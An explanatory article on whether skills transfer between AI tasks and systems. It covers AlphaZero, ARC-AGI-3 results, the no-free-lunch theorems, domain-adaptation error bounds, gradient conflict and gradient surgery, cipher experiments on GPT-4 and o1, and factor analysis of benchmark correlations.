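# Does skill transfer between AI tasks and systems that have different objectives and constraints?

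## What does it mean for a skill to transfer?

In machine learning, *transfer* is the effect that training on one task has on how well a system performs another, or how quickly it learns it. A network that has learned to recognise cars in photographs may need fewer examples to learn to recognise trucks. Psychologists studied transfer in people long before there were networks to train. Developers rely on it because data for the task they care about is often scarce, while data for a related task is plentiful. Transfer matters more now that one language model may write software, check proofs and answer medical questions, because it determines whether progress at one of these tasks brings progress at the others.

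### Objectives and constraints

Much of what a system learns depends on its *objective*, the quantity that training increases or decreases, such as the error in predicting the next word or the share of correct answers. It must also work within *constraints*, which are limits on response time, memory, available data or acceptable error. A chess engine, a chatbot and a driving system have different objectives and constraints.

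| System | What training rewards | Time to act | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | The result of the game: win, draw or loss | Perhaps a minute per move | A lost game |
| Chatbot | Predicting text accurately, then giving answers that people or automatic checks approve | Seconds, or many minutes on a hard problem | Anything from a small correction to harmful medical advice |
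| Driving system | Matching good human driving, or making safe progress along a route | A fraction of a second | Possibly a life |

The chess engine also has exact rules and can play millions of games against itself, whereas a real car cannot learn by crashing. A skill that works under one set of constraints may be useless under another. For example, a program that needs a minute to find the right move would not help a car that has to brake immediately.

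A chatbot is trained on several objectives in turn. The first and largest stage, *pre-training*, adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts a huge body of text well. The result is a *base model*, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model then learns to imitate example answers written by people or by another model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, it tries problems without needing to be shown how to solve them, and earns a reward when an automatic check accepts its answer, for instance when a sum is correct or a piece of code passes its tests.

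*Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe published in full, combines these two later stages with *preference tuning*, in which the model learns from judgements about which answers are better. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the recipe used only about 10,000 prompts for its verifiable rewards, and by 2026 leading models were going through many more rounds of training. A finished chatbot depends on transfer between objectives, because what it learned by predicting text has to stay useful when it is rewarded for getting sums right.

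### The network, the method and the know-how

When people say a skill "carried over" from one AI system to another, they may mean that the trained network itself performs a new task, that the same learning method succeeds at the new task starting from scratch, or that the developers reused their know-how and equipment.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, shows why it helps to distinguish these. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. A network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure uses both to explore promising lines of play. The program plays itself, and training then adjusts the network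 to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. With nearly identical settings for all three games, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two hours.

The team nevertheless trained a separate network for each game, starting each time from random parameters, so nothing the chess network had learned went into the shogi network. The method transferred, along with the equipment, which consisted of 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the networks. The method is therefore what is general in AlphaZero, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong.

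Know-how can be much less portable. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, observes that neither Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, nor what its engineers learned by building it extended beyond similar board games. More recently, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI on unfamiliar tasks. It scored 97.1% on a known game when engineers wrapped it in hand-crafted software, and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Since the model was the same in both games, much of the skill evidently lay in the software.

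These differences affect what a new task requires. If the network transfers, a new task may need almost no additional resources. If only the method transfers, each task needs its own data and computing power, and it also needs engineers where success depends on know-how.

### Positive and negative, near and far

Transfer is *positive* when earlier training helps with the new task, *zero* when it makes no difference and *negative* when it hurts. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) gives the last case a precise form. Take a learning algorithm *A*, data *S* from the old task and data *T* from the new one. Transfer is negative if

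error of *A*(*S*, *T*) > error of *A*(nothing, *T*),

where both errors are on the new task. The algorithm has to be the same on both sides. Otherwise a poor algorithm that ignored the old data altogether would count as a case of negative transfer, merely because a better algorithm exists.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, found something like negative transfer when it examined 160 attempts by two leading models of spring 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and chose its moves accordingly. Confirming that this was negative transfer would require a comparison with a model that had never read about Breakout.

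*Near transfer* is transfer to a task that closely resembles the trained one, and *far transfer* is transfer to a task that shares little with it. Researchers also call tasks *in-domain* if they are of the kind the system trained on and *out-of-domain* if they are not. Distance between tasks has no natural unit, so Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, created a scale for one field, competitive programming. They trained two versions of a small language model on 64 problems, one by imitating reference solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, and tested both on problems that shared less and less with the originals. To make the comparison fair, they chose points in training at which both versions solved about 70% of the original problems. The gains below are in percentage points over the starting model, which solved between 22% and 29% of the problems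 at each distance.

| Test problem | Gain from imitation | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, solved in another programming language | +20 | +38 |
| Same problem, retold with a new story | 0 | +14 |
| Different problem from the same family | −6 | +8 |
| Programming problem chosen without regard to the original | −2 | +12 |

Changing the cover story of the problems was enough to erase the model's gains from imitation, while its gains from reinforcement learning extended to the problems least like those it trained on. Each row has 64 problems, so a difference of two points means little. Even the least similar problems were still competitive programming, so the result does not show whether either kind of training would improve an essay.

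The distance between two tasks can also depend on the direction of transfer. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) covers puzzles drawn on grids of coloured cells. One model lost 44.2 points when it was trained on small grids and tested on large ones, but only 13.6 points when it was trained on large grids and tested on small ones.

### Three measurements that can disagree

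The most direct measurement is performance on the new task with no further training, often called *zero-shot* performance. Another is how much sooner the system reaches a set standard than one trained from scratch. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls the initial advantage over a system starting from scratch a *jumpstart* and the reduction in training a gain in *time to threshold*. A third measurement is how well the system still performs the old task, which the first two don't cover.

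Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, put two of these into formulas. Write *R*(*i*, *j*) for accuracy on task *j* just after training on task *i*, and *b*(*j*) for the accuracy of an untrained network on task *j*. With two tasks,

forward transfer = *R*(1, 2) − *b*(2)

backward transfer = *R*(2, 1) − *R*(1, 1).

With more tasks, transfer is averaged across them. Large negative backward transfer is called *catastrophic forgetting*, which means that learning the new task has destroyed skill at the old one.

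Suppose a company trains a network to sort English letters among ten departments, and it reaches 90% accuracy after 20,000 letters. The company then tries it on Spanish letters without further training. It gets 10% right, the same as guessing, so forward transfer is zero. But it needs only 5,000 Spanish letters to reach 90%, where a fresh network would need 20,000, a 75% saving in training. Afterwards, its accuracy on English letters has dropped from 90% to 60%, a backward transfer of −30 points. The same network therefore shows zero, positive or negative transfer, depending on which of these the company measures.

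Whether transfer saves training time also depends on whether the time spent on the old task is counted. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* distinguishes *weak transfer*, which leaves that time out, from *strong transfer*, which includes it. If the company wanted the English network only as a start on Spanish, it used 25,000 letters when 20,000 would have been enough.

Real networks produce this sort of disagreement too. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) moved trained AlphaZero-type networks from one board game to another, which AlphaZero's developers had not tried. With no further training, most of the moved networks won close to 0% of their games against networks trained on the new game. A striking exception was a network from Minishogi, a miniature form of shogi, which won 97%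 of its games at full shogi. Training time may explain part of that result, because every network trained for 20 hours and a network on a small board gets through more training in that time.

Many networks moved between games won by completing a line of pieces were nearly useless at the new game at first, but after another 20 hours of training on it, they beat networks trained only on that game. This is weak transfer, since the moved networks had trained for 40 hours in all and the others for only 20. Even with the extra training, networks moved from Diagonal Hex to Hex often remained far worse than networks trained only on Hex, which suggests that learning Diagonal Hex first hurt them. The two games look similar to a person, since both involve connecting pieces, but in the versions tested only diagonal links count in Diagonal Hex and only orthogonal links count in Hex. Ties are also common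 in some versions of Diagonal Hex but cannot occur in Hex.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

All of these measurements are based on skill at particular tasks. Chollet considers this the wrong way to measure generality, because developers can produce skill at any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. His example is a lookup table that stores the right action for a vast number of video game situations and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. Given enough data, the table would play well, but it would be no better at learning anything else.

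Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks required it to generalise. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. The developers' knowledge also counts, so a task is fully new only if neither the system nor its developers have encountered it. On this view, AlphaZero should be judged by its training algorithm rather than by the chess network, which is only the algorithm's fixed output.

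The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has turned this idea into a test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs to do this compared with people. In March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

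On its own terms, this is learning at least as efficient as a human's. But the action count starts when the model first encounters a game, so it excludes what the model learned in training. The foundation warns that developers can have a model generate, solve and train on millions of similar puzzles until a "new" one requires little adaptation, and it believes this happened with its two earlier tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes Chollet's approach, arguing that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. ARC Prize also declines to call the result proof of general intelligence, because its games have fixed rules and closed goals.

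### Signs of broad and narrow transfer

Evidence for broad transfer would be a gain that persists as new tasks share less with the training, including on tasks the developers had not seen and tasks with a different objective or tighter constraints. The system would also learn further tasks from less data, even counting the data from its earlier training, and would keep its old skills. *CrossEnv* (2026) provides partial evidence. It trained small language models to carry out jobs across several pieces of software in at most 14 steps, then tested them on unseen combinations of software and on jobs of up to 28 steps. All three models improved on the new combinations. On the longer jobs, the two larger models kept improving as training went on, while the smallest got worse late in training. However, the objective barely changed, because all the jobs were ones that a program could check.

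Transfer is narrow if the gain disappears when someone rewords the problem or enlarges the grid, or if every new task needs its own data or hand-built software. It is also narrow if a score rises sharply on a public test but barely changes on a private test of the same ability. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record, and the ARC Prize Foundation attributed this to stronger reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, the model improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. A general improvement in reasoning should have raised both scores by about the same amount. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on puzzles of that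 genre, though the Witness results don't show what data Anthropic used.

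## What does theory say about when transfer is possible?

In theory, training on one task can help with another only if the tasks share some structure that the system can learn. Even then, transfer is limited where the right behaviour for one task is wrong for the other. Theory cannot predict the amount of transfer in a particular case, such as how much a chess network will help with shogi.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

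The best-known result in this area concerns tasks that have nothing reliably in common. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered an algorithm that searches a finite set of options for a good one. A problem *f* gives every option one of a finite number of values, and the algorithm learns a value only by trying that option. It chooses each new option in light of the values it has seen so far, and repeated tries don't count. Let *d* be the sequence of values it has seen after *m* tries. Then for any two algorithms *A* and *B*, and any *d*,

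sum over all *f* of P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *A*) = sum over all *f* of P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *B*),

where P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *A*) is the probability that *A* sees the sequence *d* on problem *f*. If every possible problem is equally likely, all algorithms therefore have the same chance of seeing any given sequence. It follows that any measure of success based on those values has the same average for every algorithm, including one that picks options at random.

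Three boxes are enough to check this by hand. Each box contains a prize (1) or nothing (0), so there are eight possible problems. Algorithm *A* opens box 1 and then box 2. Algorithm *B* opens box 3 first. If it finds a prize there, it opens box 2 next; otherwise it opens box 1.

| Boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Values *A* sees | Values *B* sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
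| 0 1 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Across the eight problems, both algorithms encounter each of the four possible sequences twice, and both find a prize in six problems. Now suppose that whoever fills the boxes always puts a prize in box 3 and never in box 1. Only problems 001 and 011 remain, and *B* succeeds on both while *A* succeeds on only one. *A* does better on the other six problems, succeeding on five while *B* succeeds on four.

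*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes a parallel result for learning from examples, where the algorithm sees some of the answers and has to predict the rest. If boxes 1 and 2 both contain prizes, two problems are still possible, one with a prize in box 3 and one without, so guessing "prize" is no better than guessing "nothing". Averaged over every possible world, experience with old cases doesn't help predict new ones. On this average, even the standard practice of testing several learning methods on held-out data and keeping the best does no better than keeping the worst.

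Wolpert and Macready's theorem leaves out running time, which matters for transfer. They compare algorithms by number of tries, so two that are equal by this measure could still differ greatly under a tight limit on response time.

### Why real tasks are different

The equality depends on which problems go into the average. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that it holds for a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. The pair 001 and 011 fails this test because moving the prize in 001 from box 3 to box 2 gives 010, which is not in the pair. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to pass it.

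*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) goes further and names a kind of structure that real tasks share, which is low *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list, and the chance of shortening such a list by even 21 bits is less than one in a million. An average over all possible problems therefore consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern to learn, whereas real data usually compress well.

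They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even in data very different from what the networks were designed for. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel for each column. Networks designed for photographs learned to predict the labels well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. In another, the probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to generate it. Untrained versions of GPT-2, with random parameters, also tended to produce repetitive sequences.

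Wolpert had rejected earlier arguments like this. He accepts that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones, but points out that this alone doesn't justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm may suit a different structure from the one those problems have. In his view, people who argue for favouring short programs simply assume that the world favours them too. Goldblum and colleagues do rely on that assumption, but their measurements of real data give a reason to accept it. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about whether the theorem matters in practice.

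The experiment with tables supports only the transfer of a method and a network design, as with AlphaZero, because Goldblum and colleagues trained a network on each table's own data. Although tasks are all simple in this sense, the solution to one may be no use for another. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee that a network can learn a task. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the network design behind today's chatbots, do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out some simple algorithms.

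### A limit on error in a new domain

To find out whether a trained system will work on a new task, one has to compare the two tasks directly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do this for tasks with a yes-or-no answer. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the mail of current users, the *source*, and then given to a new user, the *target*. For any filter *h* that the system is able to learn,

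target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + *D*/2 + λ.

Each error is the share of messages that *h* gets wrong. *D* measures the distance between the two collections of mail, ignoring which messages are spam. Any two filters disagree on some share of the current users' mail and some share of the new user's mail. *D* is twice the largest difference between these two shares that any pair of filters can produce. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single filter can achieve.

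To prove the bound, let *k* be the filter that achieves λ, meaning that its error rates on the source mail and the new user's mail add up to λ. On the new user's mail, *h* can be wrong only where *k* is wrong or where *h* and *k* disagree. They disagree at most *D*/2 more often on that mail than on the source mail, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The error of *h* on the new user's mail is therefore at most its source error plus *D*/2 plus λ.

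In a hypothetical example, Alice and Bob are new users. Alice's mail differs from the current users' mail, but she agrees with them about what counts as spam. Bob gets the same mail as the current users, but he wants to read newsletters, which make up 20% of it and which everyone else treats as spam.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of the filter | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| *D*/2 | 0.10 | 0 |
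| λ | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Upper limit on target error | 0.17 | 0.24 |

For Bob, λ is 0.20 because whether a filter blocks a newsletter or lets it through, it is wrong for either Bob or the current users. λ also sets a lower limit on Bob's error, since a filter's error rates on the current users' mail and on Bob's must add up to at least λ. A filter that is wrong on 4% of the current users' mail must therefore be wrong on at least 16% of Bob's. More mail from the current users could reduce the source error to zero, and the upper and lower limits would then meet at 20%, because a filter that matches the current users' wishes perfectly is wrong about every newsletter Bob receives.

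One remedy is to give the filter the user's name as an input. A single rule can then block newsletters for the current users and deliver them to Bob, which reduces λ to zero. But two filters with this input can agree on all of the current users' mail and disagree on all of Bob's, so *D*/2 rises from 0 to its maximum of 1. The filter still needs information about what Bob wants, either from his own mail or from an instruction.

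For modern networks, the bound is usually too loose to give a useful number, partly because *D* depends on the worst pair of rules the network could represent, even if training would never produce them. A large network can tell photographs from drawings, so it could represent two rules that agree on every photograph and disagree on every drawing. *D*/2 is then about 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%, even for a network that recognises cats well in both.

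Estimating *D* from a limited number of examples adds a further term,

4 √[(2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m*],

where *m* is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain and 1 − δ is the confidence required. The *VC dimension*, *v*, is the largest number of examples that the available rules can label in every possible way, and it tends to grow with the size of the network. If *v* and *m* are both one million, the term comes to more than 20, although an error rate can never exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take over 80 billion examples from each domain.

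Goldblum and colleagues prefer bounds that depend on how simple the learned rule is, since networks often do well even though they can represent a vast number of bad rules. In their experiment with tables, such a bound came close to the networks' actual error. But a tighter bound would not help Bob, because his difficulty comes from what he and the other users want, regardless of the network's size.

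### What one training step does to another task

The bound compares a trained system on two tasks. Theory can also describe what happens during training. Networks learn by *gradient descent*. The *gradient* of a task's error is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, giving how quickly the error rises as that parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters a little in the direction opposite to the gradient.

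Let *a* be the gradient for task A and *b* the gradient for task B at the network's current parameters θ. A step of size η on task A changes the parameters to θ − η*a*. For a small change in the parameters, the change in B's error is approximately the dot product of that change with *b*, so

new error on B ≈ old error on B − η(*a* · *b*).

The dot product of the two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If it is positive, the step on A also reduces the error on B, and if it is negative, the step increases the error on B.

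Suppose a network has two parameters, and let *a* = (2, 1) and η = 0.01. The three versions of task B below have gradients of the same length but different directions.

| Relation between the tasks | Gradient *b* | *a* · *b* | Approximate change in B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (1, 2) | 2 + 2 = 4 | −0.04 |
| Independence | (−1, 2) | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | (−2, 1) | −4 + 1 = −3 | +0.03 |

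When the tasks conflict, lowering the second parameter helps both, but lowering the first helps A and hurts B. A network trained only on A would gradually lose skill at B, which is one way specialised training causes forgetting.

The formula is approximate because the gradient changes as the parameters move. Its accuracy depends on the *curvature* of the error, which is how quickly the gradient changes. A dot product measured at the start of training may therefore not predict the effect of a thousand steps. For example, the gradients of two tasks may agree while a network is learning what the tasks share, then conflict once only the differences are left to learn.

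### Removing conflict from the gradients

A developer who wants one network to do both tasks can train it on them together, adding the two gradients at every step. This often works even when the gradients conflict. For example, (2, 1) and (−2, 1) sum to (0, 2), and a small step against that sum reduces both errors. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflict does serious damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the curvature is high. The larger gradient then dominates the sum, and because of the curvature, the step helps the dominant task less and hurts the other task more than expected from the gradients alone.

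Their remedy, gradient surgery, is to alter the gradients before adding them. If *a* · *b* is negative, they replace *a* with

*a* − [(*a* · *b*) / (*b* · *b*)] *b*,

which removes the part of *a* that works directly against *b*. They then treat *b* in the same way, using the original *a*. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

Suppose A's gradient is ten times longer than before, at (20, 10), while B's is still (−2, 1). The plain sum is (18, 11). Its dot product with B's gradient is −25, so the joint step makes B worse. Surgery changes A's gradient to (8, 16) and B's to (−0.8, 1.6), which add up to (7.2, 17.6). The dot product of this new sum with B's original gradient is 3.2, so both tasks improve, although A improves about a third less than with the plain sum.

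Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm with 50 tasks, such as pressing a button. An ordinary network trained on all the tasks together learned fewer than half of them. With gradient surgery, a single network learned about 70%. Separate networks for each task did as well but needed about 15 million more samples. The tasks therefore shared something useful, and interference had prevented the ordinary network from benefiting from it.

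*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that gradient surgery has no clear objective of its own, and that with several tasks it works well only if the order of the corrections is random. This suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right. Yu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, training on two tasks with surgery ends either at the best joint solution or at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed, so surgery removes both and learning stops. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice, because each step uses a random sample of the data.

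### Too little capacity, or contradictory demands

Whether a bigger network would help depends on where the conflict comes from. For example, a network might have only one parameter, *w*, and output *w* for every input. Task A requires the output 1 and task B requires 0. If the error is the squared distance from the right answer, the best compromise is *w* = 0.5, with an error of 0.25 on each task.

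If task A consists of English letters and task B of Spanish ones, the only problem is that the network has too little capacity. A second parameter would let it produce one output for English and another for Spanish, reducing both errors to zero. The gradients would no longer conflict, since each task would affect only its own parameter. Large networks have enough capacity for many such arrangements, but training isn't guaranteed to find them.

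If both tasks consist of the same letters, adding parameters will not help, because the network has to give a single answer to each letter and that answer is wrong for one of the tasks. The total error cannot fall below 0.5, just as λ could not fall below 0.20 for Bob's newsletters. Only a change to the input can resolve this, such as an instruction stating which answer the user wants. Chatbots receive such instructions all the time, which is one reason a single model can write both a terse summary and a long explanation of the same document. The contradiction returns when the instruction is missing or ambiguous.

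Something similar may explain why networks that Soemers and colleagues transferred from Diagonal Hex to Hex often did badly. Positions that look the same in both games can require different moves because different connections count in each game.

### Traces of the training objective

The objective a network first trained on can affect how well it does another task, even when the two tasks do not contradict each other. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for this effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had learned mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. They expected the models to do better when the task is common in text, and when the answer is likely as text, even where how common the task is and how likely the answer is should not matter.

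One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The procedure is the same for every shift, but some shifts are far more common online. A shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible shifts, told the models which shift they used, and gave them an example.

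GPT-4 correctly decoded 82% of sentences written in a shift cipher with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with every other shift. Anyone who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 could be expected to undo a shift of 2, so this is a failure of very near transfer, even though the three tasks don't contradict each other. The model seems to have learned a few familiar ciphers separately instead of a procedure that covers them all.

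The results for sorting support this explanation. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. McCoy and colleagues estimated that alphabetical order is about 150 times more common in internet text. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

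To test the effect of likely answers, they kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. They replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the result into nonsense. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. The reason they give starts from the fact that the best guess at a hidden message is the one that maximises

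P(coded text | message) × P(message).

Only one message fits a given cipher text, so how likely that message is as ordinary English should not affect the decoding. But if a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, it gives several messages some probability, and it is more likely to output one that reads naturally. GPT-4 once decoded the cipher text for "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

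McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts to compare which versions of these tasks were harder, and did not claim that language models are unable to do them. The following year, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in steps before it answers. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, but a gap reappeared on harder versions, such as sorting words that all began with the letter "i". On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

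o1 sometimes needed more reasoning to reach the same accuracy. For example, it was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it produced far more reasoning text for the second letters, which people rarely use. Training on a new objective had therefore reduced the influence of the old one without removing it. Some of the remaining influence slowed its responses, which would matter in a system that has to respond quickly.

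By 2026, general-purpose models could solve ciphers much harder than these. Carter Church, an AI engineer with no codebreaking experience, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a scan of a coded letter that Napoleon had ordered in 1809. Its cipher used 155 different signs, with several for each common letter of the alphabet, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. The model searched the web and found a historian's partial key, which gave the meaning of 33 signs. Nobody had connected the key with this letter. The model then helped build a program to work out the rest, according to Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026). It ran for a total of about six hours.

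GPT-4's difficulty with a shift of 2 is clearly no guide to what current models can do. We can't tell from the letter whether they still favour likely text, because the correct solution was a sensible military report in French, which such a preference would have helped them find. The program also did part of the work, and running code was one of the remedies McCoy and colleagues had suggested.

The letter was one of many such successes. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October 2026 that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. He thinks some of the rest could remain unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data to work with.

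## Do scores that rise together show one underlying ability?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects are very different. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured this by comparing how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

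Scores that rise together across models do not establish that a single general ability lies behind them, or that training which improves one score would improve the rest. The correlation comes from comparing finished models, so it does not measure transfer, which is a change that training causes within one model. People's test scores also correlate, yet training a person in one skill does little for distant ones.

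### Factor analysis on a small scale

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests were all positively correlated. He proposed that one general ability, which he called *g*, contributed to every test, and his method for finding it became *factor analysis*. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how researchers apply factor analysis to AI, treating benchmarks as the test questions and models as the people answering them. The analogy is purely mathematical, so it does not require models to think like people.

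Suppose five models take three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 70 |

Mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.8 with both coding and law scores, and coding and law have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. Rescaling each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 makes the total variance 3. *Principal component analysis* then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.59 for mathematics and 0.57 for each of the others, and the sum has a variance of 2.53. This *first component* holds 2.53/3, or 84%, of the variance, so one number per model captures most of the table. The second component, the difference between coding and law, holds another 10% and separates model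 D from models C and E.

Factor analysis in the strict sense assumes that each rescaled score has two parts:

score = loading × general factor + a part specific to that test.

If the parts specific to each test are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of about 0.96 for mathematics and 0.84 for both coding and law reproduce all three correlations. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that comes from the factor, which averages 77% across the three tests. The first component's 84% is higher because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

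Both figures mostly restate how strongly the tests correlate. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the first component's share is exactly

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

Twelve tests with correlations of 0.79 would give 81%, whatever made them correlate.

### One dimension dominates

Researchers have run this kind of analysis on several large collections of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten well-known benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used the WILD dataset. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 kinds of reasoning problem from a public leaderboard. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard of leading models.

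All four used *parallel analysis* to decide how many dimensions were real. This method generates many random tables of the same size as the actual data and keeps only the dimensions in the data that are larger than almost all their random counterparts.

| Study | Scores analysed | Share held by the largest dimension | Dimensions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% of all variance | 1 |
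| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% of all variance | 1 |
| Kearns | 19 kinds of reasoning problem | 72% of the variance the problems share | 5 |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | The WILD dataset | Almost 70% of all variance | 3 |

All four studies find one dominant dimension, but they differ in how many others they find. Sample size explains part of the difference, because a minor dimension is hard to distinguish from chance in a small table of scores.

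Four of the 12 benchmarks, which Zhu calls "economic", imitate paid professional work or jobs that take many steps with software tools. Zhu tested whether these four form a factor of their own, as they should if skill at such work is separate from skill at exams, and found that they do not. The second component had a variance of only 0.91, less than that of a single test, while random tables of the same size reached 1.57. The snapshot covered 421 configurations, counting one model at several reasoning settings as several configurations, but the main results rest on the 96 that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

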